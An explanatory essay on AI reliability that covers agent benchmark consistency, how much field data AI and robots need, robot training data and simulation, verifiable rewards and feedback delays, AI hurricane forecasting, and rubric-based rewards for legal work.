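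The grading was strict. In one task the agent had to choose a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent did not name the files behind its choice, which the user had asked for. An AI judge did most of the grading. Human reviewers disagreed with 16 of the 80 failing marks they checked and 12 of the 198 passing ones. They checked single criteria rather than whole tasks, so their review does not show whether the true success rate is above or below 62.5%.

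Other failures would have cost money. In a task about freight bills, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Even Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), in which a company tests its own assistant, reports that the assistant completed only 71% of its tasks. A traveller might use such an assistant to find flights, but would want to check the dates and price before paying.

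### Success once and success every time

Koc and colleagues also gave each agent three attempts at every task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three in 48.8% of cases, failed all three in 24.9% and had mixed results in the remaining 26.3%. If every attempt had the same 62.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded on all three in only 24% of cases. So the model is much closer to Narayanan's predictable agent, which always solves the same tasks, than to his erratic one. Some of the mixed results may also come from the judge, which gave both a pass and a fail to six of 40 unchanged submissions when it graded them repeatedly.

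A predictable agent is useful only if someone can tell beforehand which tasks it will get right. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by asking agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better than earlier ones did. Their confidence also generally became better at separating successes from failures in simulated airline customer service, but not in web research, where some of the newest models were worse. An airline might be able to send the doubtful cases to a person, but someone using an agent for open-ended research would have less idea which answers to check.

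Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, even though they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

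Their main finding, that overall reliability has barely improved, partly reflects how they built the score. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and the consistency part averages outcomes, the steps taken and the resources used, so consistency of outcomes makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent that always books the right flight still loses marks if it searches in a different order each time, a variation that matters to an auditor but hardly to a passenger. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. The low consistency of outcomes is more worrying than the small change in the overall score.

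Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly, even in simple question answering. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 21 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The median model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly under every wording, but 76.6% under at least one. The models were not strong, since the median one answered only 2.9% correctly on a harder test of facts.

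The strongest models do far better on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

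| Test | One try | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, everyday tasks, three tries | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all models and set-ups, same tasks | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| Median of 21 models, TruthfulQA, reworded questions | 49.3% | 76.6% | 18.5% |
| Top five models, *Humanity's First Exam* | 96–98% | 100% | 85.8% |

Some drop is unavoidable when a model has to be right several times in a row. At 97% per try, four independent tries all succeed 89% of the time. The 85.8% is close to that, so it shows how much a 3% error rate matters when someone relies on the system repeatedly, but it does not reveal a weakness that the single-try score had hidden. The 3% is also not an everyday failure rate, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in the spring of 2026.

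### Has a real-world skill come out of a laboratory?

Driving does not yet show that general training can stand in for experience in the field. Waymo and Tesla both relied on a great deal of real driving, and Waabi's trucks still carry an observer on public roads. Waymo's driving skill has carried over to new cities, but going from one city to another is a much smaller step than going from video games to legal work. Robot developers are attempting a larger step than Waymo's by training general models on data from many machines.

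Cotra's other example, the machine-learning engineer, should be easier. AI companies can watch their own agents do this work, and a program can often check the result at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's report that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI says people are still central to its AI development. This is impressive progress, but these agents are not the dependable engineer Cotra had in mind. *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, that covers a wider range of jobs. Agents completed about a quarter of its tasks.

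None of the results that would change Narayanan's mind has clearly appeared, but this supports his view less than it may seem to. Agents could be failing because their general training is still inadequate, not because they lack experience in the field. If a dependable assistant arrived next year, it wouldn't settle whether general training is enough, because millions of people already use assistants and their developers can learn from that use. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can't measure transfer properly without knowing what a model was trained on.

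### Four ways to need less field data

The best-understood mechanism is shared features. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a network learns features that are useful for many tasks, such as the grammar of a sentence or the outline of a person. Later training can reuse these features instead of learning them again from scarce examples. Howard and Ruder (2018) tested this directly in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. Their pretrained model, given 100 labelled examples, matched one trained from scratch on 10 to 20 times as many.

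That is a real saving, but far less than a thousandfold. The task was also sorting film reviews and news articles, where average accuracy is what matters. Shared features probably help less with the long tail, since a rare situation may be dangerous because of what it does not share with common ones. Waymo has applied the same principle in its cars, replacing many specialised programs, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer, larger models. It gives no figure for how much driving this saves.

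In in-context learning, the user puts instructions or examples into the model's input, and the model applies them without further training. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model could learn a new language from a phrasebook. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes a test of this kind with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a grammar book and other reference materials, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Cotra had found an earlier experiment of this type unsatisfying because it did not produce fluency, and the same objection applies here.

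A firm could give an AI agent its manuals and last month's cases. Where the firm has written its knowledge down, this might greatly reduce the training data needed. It would help little with the tacit knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, because no manual covers what staff do without thinking.

Reasoning may help with scenes a system has never seen. A vision-language model, which learns from both images and text, may be able to use its general training to interpret a police officer's signals to drivers at a crash site, even if few driving recordings include such a scene. Waymo uses such models for this purpose. In *EMMA* (2024), Waymo researchers adapted Google's Gemini to plan a car's path from camera images. The planned paths improved by 6.7% when the model first wrote out its reasoning about important objects and the car's next move. The comparison used recorded drives, so it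 didn't measure how many crashes the reasoning would prevent.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with police officers on the road, and larger models may not solve every such problem. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fits curves to the errors of five series of vision-language models. In most cases, the projected error falls almost to zero as the models grow and process images in more detail. But in 20% of the perception curves and 33% of the reasoning curves, it levels off at 20% or more.

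Self-checking is the skill on which Cotra's argument depends most. If an agent makes errors at rate e and catches and corrects a share c of them, the remaining error rate is

e × (1 − c)

Catching 90% of errors adds one nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%. For GPT-6 Astra to rise from 62.5% to 99% on the everyday tasks, it would have to catch about 97% of its failures. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors would be enough if their misses were independent, because together they would catch 99%. But an agent that triple-checks its own work may well miss the same errors each time.

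More reasoning has so far helped little. When Koc and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra from its lowest to its highest setting for reasoning effort, its success rate rose from 60.1% to 64.3%, which removed only about a tenth of its failures. Gemini 4 Carbon, another leading model, did slightly worse with more effort. Some of the extra effort presumably goes into checking, though it is not the same as a dedicated check. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning may not help a model that has misread a picture.

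Well-timed checks look more promising. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes customer-service agents that stop and reconsider when a request, the customer's records and the planned changes might conflict. In flight-booking cases where this reliably helped, the benefit came mainly from pausing just before a risky change, such as cancelling one reservation to make another. Such a check needs no extra bookings to learn from, but its designers have to know which actions are risky.

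### Learning a job and proving it

Suppose Cotra's optimistic numbers are right and an AI lawyer needs only 10,000 real examples to learn the work. If it then handles another 10,000 cases without a serious mistake, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that such mistakes happen in fewer than about one case in 3,300. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million cases without a serious mistake, however few examples the system had learned from. A system that learns quickly also starts the job with a shorter track record, so proving that it is reliable may take longer than training it.

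For many jobs, the time needed to prove an AI reliable hardly matters. To show that an assistant gets at least 99.9% of flight bookings right, a developer needs about 3,000 in a row without an error. A service with 10 million users could collect that many in a day if one user in 3,000 booked a flight, and customers would soon complain about a wrong date. Wrong bookings are also common enough to count, and refunding them is cheap. The main obstacle for AI travel agents is therefore learning the job rather than proving they can do it, and better general training could change that quickly. Proof remains slow where the failures that matter are both rare and grave, as with deaths on the road.

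General training could still reduce the field experience needed to prove a system reliable, if the system's record in other jobs counted as evidence about the new one. In the Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues, strong prior confidence in a car's safety reduces the miles it must drive without a death. A general model might earn that confidence if it had been used in many kinds of work and had failed in each about as rarely as its developer predicted. Present models have no such record. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same models, over the same period, became moderately more reliable at airline service but hardly more reliable at web research. A good record in one job is therefore still poor evidence about the next.

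## How do robots learn when there is little robot data?

Language models learn so much in pretraining because people had already put vast amounts of text on the internet. Nobody has made a comparable record of physical work. To fold a towel, a robot has to learn which motor commands to send in response to its camera images, and someone has to run a robot to record those commands. A video of a person folding a towel doesn't include motor commands or show how hard the fingers pressed.

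### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025) estimated the shortage of robot data in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had made in under a year. At that pace, collecting an equally large robot dataset would take 100,000 years.

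The estimate holds only if collection stays at that pace, robots need as much data as language models, and an hour of robot recordings is worth an hour of reading.

Collection has already sped up enormously. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist in November 2025, reports 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. One of its headings, "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", seems premature, because collecting 100,000 years of recordings at 10,000 hours a week would still take about 1,700 years. But the company had half a million hours by April 2026, and if that total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of recordings in 11 years.

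Robots may also need less data than language models, because most robot models start from a vision-language model that can already recognize a towel. But an hour of towel folding is mostly repetition, whereas an hour of reading can cover many subjects. Nobody knows whether, on balance, robots need more or less data than language models.

Goldberg expects large models to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but not as soon as Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang do. According to The Robot Report, they expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons or butlers within a few years. Goldberg proposes combining machine learning with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to do a narrow job and collect data while doing it. In four years, Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of recordings from machines that sorted over 100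 million packages.

### What each kind of data leaves out

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of recording occupies both a robot and a skilled operator. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports recording 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels, which would take one operator about 18 working weeks for two tasks. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, so their movements are slow and less fluid.

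Collecting training data from people using handheld grippers is cheaper than collecting it with robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses over 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers and cameras in homes, shops, offices and factories. Generalist has people wear pincers that record small movements and images (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). These recordings don't include the robot's arm, which may not be able to reach everywhere a human arm can. Xiaomi therefore added a second stage of training with about 10,000 hours of data, most of it from robots.

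Ordinary video is the most plentiful source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but computers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Dyna Robotics (2026) instead pretrained a model on more than a million hours of video filmed from roughly the worker's point of view, though such video still doesn't record forces.

Robots can also practise on their own and learn from their mistakes, as cars do in simulation. But practice wears out the machines, and someone usually has to judge the result and put the objects back. QT-Opt, an early Google system that learned only to pick things up, trained on over 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

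| Recordings | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, largest dataset in Goldberg's estimate | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Handheld grippers, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Working robots, Ambi | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Wearable devices, Generalist | over 500,000 | 57 |
| First-person video, Dyna Robotics | over 1 million | 114 |
| Goldberg's target | about 880 million | 100,000 |

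### Why simulation teaches walking better than handling

Simulation could supply unlimited data, including motor commands, and it works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single control program on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training. In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). Yet Unitree, a leading maker of humanoids, says its robots in car factories do only simple assembly, less efficiently than people.

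Robots often perform worse in the real world than in simulation, and this sim-to-real gap is wider for handling objects than for walking because the contact is harder to model. Simulating a walking robot mostly requires an accurate model of its body, which its makers can measure, and of a few feet touching firm ground. A robot hand grips a different object each time. The contact points shift as it grips, the materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of the surface. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

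A simple calculation shows how much friction matters. To hold up a glass of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

N = m × g / (2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram glass, this is 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, but 5.9 newtons if water halves the friction. A robot that learned in a dry simulator to press with 4 newtons would drop the wet glass. Pressing harder is not a general solution. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the problem of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the material and too little fails to grip it.

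Developers can randomly vary friction and weights in simulation so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions. This helps most with tasks where the robot can recover from mistakes, such as walking, where it can often correct a slip with its next step. It helps less with tasks such as carrying a glass, which breaks if the robot drops it.

### Pooling data from different robots

Laboratories with small datasets can combine them, but their robots differ in embodiment, meaning their arms, grippers, sensors and ways of moving. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration of 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. RT-1-X, a fairly small model trained on the pooled data, succeeded about 50% more often on average than methods that laboratories with little data had built for their own robots. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, RT-1-X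 did no better than a model trained on that data alone, apparently because it was too small to learn from the additional data. The much larger RT-2-X did benefit, succeeding about three times as often as its predecessor, RT-2, at skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings.

Pooling requires a common format. Current systems are mostly vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the next short series of movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes each arm movement from the gripper's own point of view:

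a = T_now⁻¹ × T_target

T is the gripper's position and orientation. The researchers also align the grippers' axes, so moving five centimetres forward produces the same numbers on any arm. Every robot uses the same list of numbers, with places for arms, waist and wheels. Training ignores the places for parts a robot lacks.

This format does not specify how a robot should use a different body. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, tested whether a model could infer this. The model had learned to fold shirts from recordings of small, light arms, and the researchers ran it on a pair of much heavier industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. It folded 80% of the shirts successfully, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who had also never folded shirts with those arms. The model gripped the cloth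 from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas people had usually tilted the gripper on the smaller ones.

More data can also make a model worse. Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30% of their laundry recordings, then on larger shares that included slower and clumsier folding. Without labels, performance could fall as the data grew, because a model tends to average good and bad ways of doing a task. When each recording had labels for speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept rising, and the researchers could then ask the model for fast, high-quality work. Variety also mattered, since removing the most varied fifth of the data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

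### New homes and practice on the job

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier Physical Intelligence model that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, where it followed instructions much better than its predecessors. Across their experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Even the lower figures may overstate how well it handles new tasks, because the dataset is so large that the researchers can't be sure which skills are new.

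Practice on a particular job can raise reliability further. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, began with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They let it attempt a task, recorded whether it succeeded, and sometimes had an operator take over to correct a mistake. A second network, called a value function, learned to predict how far the robot was from finishing. Each time step costs one point, and a failure costs many more. The researchers then scored each action by its advantage:

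A = (points over the next N steps) + V(later) − V(now)

Suppose V is −100, meaning the robot is expected to need another 100 steps. Ten steps later, V is −80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule. The researchers marked actions with a high advantage as positive, retrained the model on all the recordings, and asked it for positive actions the next time it ran.

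On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, one round of 300 attempts raised the success rate above 90%. If every attempt takes the full 200 seconds allowed, four robots working in parallel finish a round in about four hours. Feedback can come this quickly because a failure produces only a badly folded shirt. The speed still depends on how quickly people can label results, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

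The same loop works with paying customers. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports results from Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat with help from remote workers. When the developers added Weave's recordings to pretraining, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. These gains are for the same work that was recorded, so they do not show how much the recordings would help in a warehouse. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes letting other firms run the loop themselves. One firm ran it for four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly.

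### Can more pretraining replace practice?

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* includes a direct test of how much general data helps. The researchers varied the amount of pretraining, gave every model the same further training with robots, and tested the models on four household tasks, such as packing a bag, in unfamiliar rooms:

| Pretraining with handheld grippers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
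| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

From 2,500 hours upwards, each doubling of the data removed about 19% of the failures. If that continued, reaching 99% would take another 15 doublings, or about 800 million hours. That is 92,000 years of recordings, which is coincidentally close to Goldberg's figure. The trend was measured over an eightfold increase in data and may not hold over a further 40,000-fold one, but it suggests that more pretraining alone would be a very slow way to reach 99%.

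Generalist got there much sooner by adding a little data from the task itself. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports 99% success on three tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns compare versions of the same model, so the difference between them measures the effect of pretraining. GEN-1 had more data, better training methods, and practice by trial and error, so its further improvement has several causes. In earlier experiments, Generalist found that the error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law with the amount of pretraining data, though its smallest models stopped improving. The quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

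GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. By the rule of three, that suggests fewer than one failure in 600. Its run of 86 T-shirts is weaker evidence, since a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would complete such a run about two times in five. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks fall short of 99% and that others need more than 99% to be useful. Success rates on harder tasks are far lower. On RoboDojo, a simulated test with 42 varied tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* had the highest average success rate of the systems compared, at 13.9%.

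### How long do robots work without help?

For decades, factory robots have run for long periods without help, but they repeat fixed movements in tightly controlled settings. Robots that handle varied objects still need human help regularly. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. Goldberg's totals work out to about 520 packages per machine per hour, so three drops an hour would be a success rate of about 99.4%. Ultra, another of Physical Intelligence's partners, ran an order-packing robot for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of the time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

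Some robots have run for longer, but not in comparable work. In a demonstration, Amin and colleagues' robot made espresso for 13 hours. In November 2026 Xiaomi showed two humanoids sorting parts in its own car factory for eight hours, and said they did so without human intervention. Maxam (2026) notes in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that Xiaomi did not publish how many parts the robots handled or their success rate for the shift. The company had reported 98% success in July. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would make about ten mistakes in eight hours.

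The market for such work is still small. Of the more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, fewer than a fifth went to manufacturing or logistics, while a third went to entertainment, according to Gasgoo. Physical Intelligence had no revenue by late October, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

Remote help lets a robot start earning money before it can work alone, and Ultra uses each intervention as training data for the next model. This works because a remote worker can usually fix a badly packed order before it causes any harm. A robot that lifted hospital patients could not learn from its failures as safely, because a failure could injure a patient.

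## Why does AI improve faster where answers can be checked quickly?

When a robot is learning to fold a shirt, someone has to look at each result and shake the shirt out for the next attempt. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer within seconds and at almost no cost. Developers call the result of such a check a verifiable reward, and they use these rewards to train language models on enormous numbers of problems.

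### Learning from right and wrong answers

Suppose a model solves a certain mathematics problem a quarter of the time. In a common method, it writes eight solutions, with enough randomness that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward r of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Each solution then gets a score

A = r − (average r of the eight)

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right one scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program adjusts the network to make the words in the right solutions slightly more likely and the words in the wrong ones slightly less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

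Training with verifiable rewards works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer. Every attempt in those groups scores zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Verifiable rewards therefore work best after pretraining, and on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

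This method needs problems with known answers. A formal proof checker removes that need, because it tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with such a checker.

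### When results are late or noisy

A 30-second check allows about a million successive trials a year:

| Time until the result | Successive trials per year | Time for ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.05 million | 5 minutes |
| 1 day | 365 | 10 days |
| 5 days | 73 | 50 days |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 50 years |

Running trials in parallel is a poor replacement for running them in succession. Suppose an engineer is looking for the best setting of a dial, and each trial shows whether the setting was too high or too low. Each trial halves the range, so ten in succession narrow it about a thousandfold. If each result takes five years, those ten trials take 50 years. The engineer could narrow the range as much in five years by testing about a thousand settings at once, but that requires a hundred times as many trials, and most of them would use a bad setting, which matters a great deal if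 the subjects are people.

Chance makes slow results even more expensive. To detect a difference δ between two versions of a system, at the usual 5% standard of significance and with 80% power, a developer needs about

n = 16 × σ²/δ²

trials of each version, where σ² is the variance of a single result. Halving the effect quadruples the number of trials. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 51%. The variance is 0.25, so the developer needs about 40,000 attempts with each version. If each attempt takes 30 seconds to run and check, a thousand computers can finish all 80,000 in 40 minutes. If each attempt is a person whose outcome takes five years, the developer needs 80,000 people and five years to learn about one small change.

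Fast checks make it practical to repeat a test many times and average out the noise. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes AI agents competing to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. The researchers ran each solution 200 times, which makes the random error in the average about 14 times smaller than in a single run.

### Which action earned the result?

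A solution to a mathematics problem may be thousands of words long, and the method above gives every word the same score, even if a single step decided the outcome. Working out which earlier action led to a result is called credit assignment. Repeated attempts eventually make this possible, because a helpful step appears more often in right solutions than in wrong ones.

When an agent gets feedback only after many actions, the other actions add noise that makes any one action's effect harder to measure. If T actions contribute equally and independently to the variation in the result, the variance is T times that of one action, and isolating one action's effect takes T times as many attempts. An agent that makes 500 decisions before getting any feedback would then need 500 times as many attempts as an agent that gets feedback on each decision.

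Temporal-difference learning reduces the problem by comparing a value function's predictions before and after each action, much as the laundry robots' training did. Suppose a backgammon program puts its chance of winning at 60% before a move and 45% after its opponent's reply. It can lower its rating of the move without waiting for the game to end, although bad dice may have caused part of the drop. Silver and Sutton credit this method with producing superhuman backgammon programs.

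A value function, which predicts the final outcome, still has to be learned from finished games, and a computer can play those very quickly. Where outcomes take years, a developer has few completed examples to train it on. Silver and Sutton note that developers of language models largely avoided value functions by asking people to judge the outputs directly. They want new methods for estimating value from long sequences that have not yet ended.

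### Two arguments from 2025

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions that make a task suitable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. He contrasts these problems with finding a new diet, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but testing it would take years.

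Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar argument that November. Unlike Wei, he included the condition that the environment be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same place (quoted in Willison, 2025). A chess game can be reset, but a patient or an economy can't.

Part of Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. He also says that benchmarks that don't meet his first four conditions struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because if researchers rarely measure progress on tasks that are hard to check, they may miss it. The stronger argument is that fast, clean checks let a network make many more useful adjustments in the same time.

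Silver and Sutton expect AI to learn from rewards in a wider range of tasks. They think human data is running out as a source of improvement, and that agents can go beyond human knowledge only by acting and observing what happens. An expert who judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it can reward only what experts already appreciate, but someone who eats the cake can report that an odd recipe worked. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on such results "grounded". An AI tutor could learn from students' exam results, and a health assistant from users' heart rate and sleep.

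Silver and Sutton are right that the world has plenty of signals for AI to learn from, but the early ones are often only loosely tied to what people care about. For example, a lower resting heart rate this month is weak evidence of a longer life. Silver and Sutton accept that new drugs will still need real trials, and suggest that the wait for physical results may provide "a natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. Their essay predicts superhuman agents, but it also includes a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

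Quick results alone are not enough for AI to improve. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI introduced a test of whether AI can learn from experience in a complex board game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says AI seems to struggle with it. A game ends soon, so slow feedback can't explain this. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since co-founded a laboratory to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

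### Mathematics and research in 2026

Progress on checkable mathematics has been as fast as Wei predicted. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the benchmark's hardest tier, and its successor Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

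AI has also improved code whose speed a computer can measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that, in January 2026, made a small program used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, over 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said the system's strategy was similar to the best humans' but "executed better". Muon, a training method that people developed through original research in 2024, cut the time in a language-model training contest by 21%.

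Epoch AI tested whether models could make an innovation of that deeper kind (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor (GPU) and told them to invent a better way to train a language model. It then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

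OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods, but its method made training much slower. Fable 5 found no useful improvement, and Owen (2026) puts its result at 2% in the full report. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

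These agents had a score to improve, but each measurement took a lot of computing time. If a training run took 50 GPU-hours, 3,000 hours would allow only 60 trials. That fits the cycle-time explanation, though the models may simply be poor at research. The standard was also high, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and many human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would fail to match it.

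Agents were also inconsistent at research in other tests. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 beat the starting methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human solution from a prominent conference paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies based on unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, cautions that agents may solve textbook research problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already refined.

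### Why hurricane forecasting moved quickly

People can die when a hurricane forecast is wrong, yet AI took the lead in this field within a few years. AI weather models have existed in some form since about 2022 and matured in the 2025 season, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts that year. New models usually take years to refine, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

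Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model can give an extra day of warning. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, it predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as well as the center, but a method that combines several models did better than either. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

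One season has few storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. But this was the second year in a row that the model's path forecasts were more accurate than the center's at most lead times.

Because a storm doesn't react to a forecast, developers can test a new model on decades of past storms and see how it would have done. Replaying a recorded drive can't show what would have happened if the car had steered differently. During a live season, forecasters can run a new model beside the old ones without acting on it and see within days how accurate it was. Every forecast also has an error that can be measured in miles, so nobody has to wait for a rare failure to judge the model. Storm forecasting suggests that high stakes slow learning mainly where an AI system has to act to learn.

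In August, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts tested a correction to its AI model, which had badly underestimated storm strength in 2025. The developers tried the correction on that season's storms and found that it cut the error threefold, so they needed new hurricanes only to confirm the result.

People need forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. Google DeepMind's predictions for Hurricane Lowell had a lower average error than the center's, but at first they shifted far more from one forecast to the next. Lowry explains that the center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials use them to decide on evacuations. A developer who trained a model only to reduce average error would overlook this need for steadiness.

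### Fast signals for slow tasks

Most valuable work has no automatic check, as Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investment firm's explainer, points out. Developers can try to make one. For a legal complaint, lawyers might write a rubric that gives points for naming the right defendant, stating the facts that each claim requires and citing real cases. An AI judge then marks each item, and the reward is

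Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the complaint meets item i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the item's weight. The model gets a score in seconds, whereas the court might take a year.

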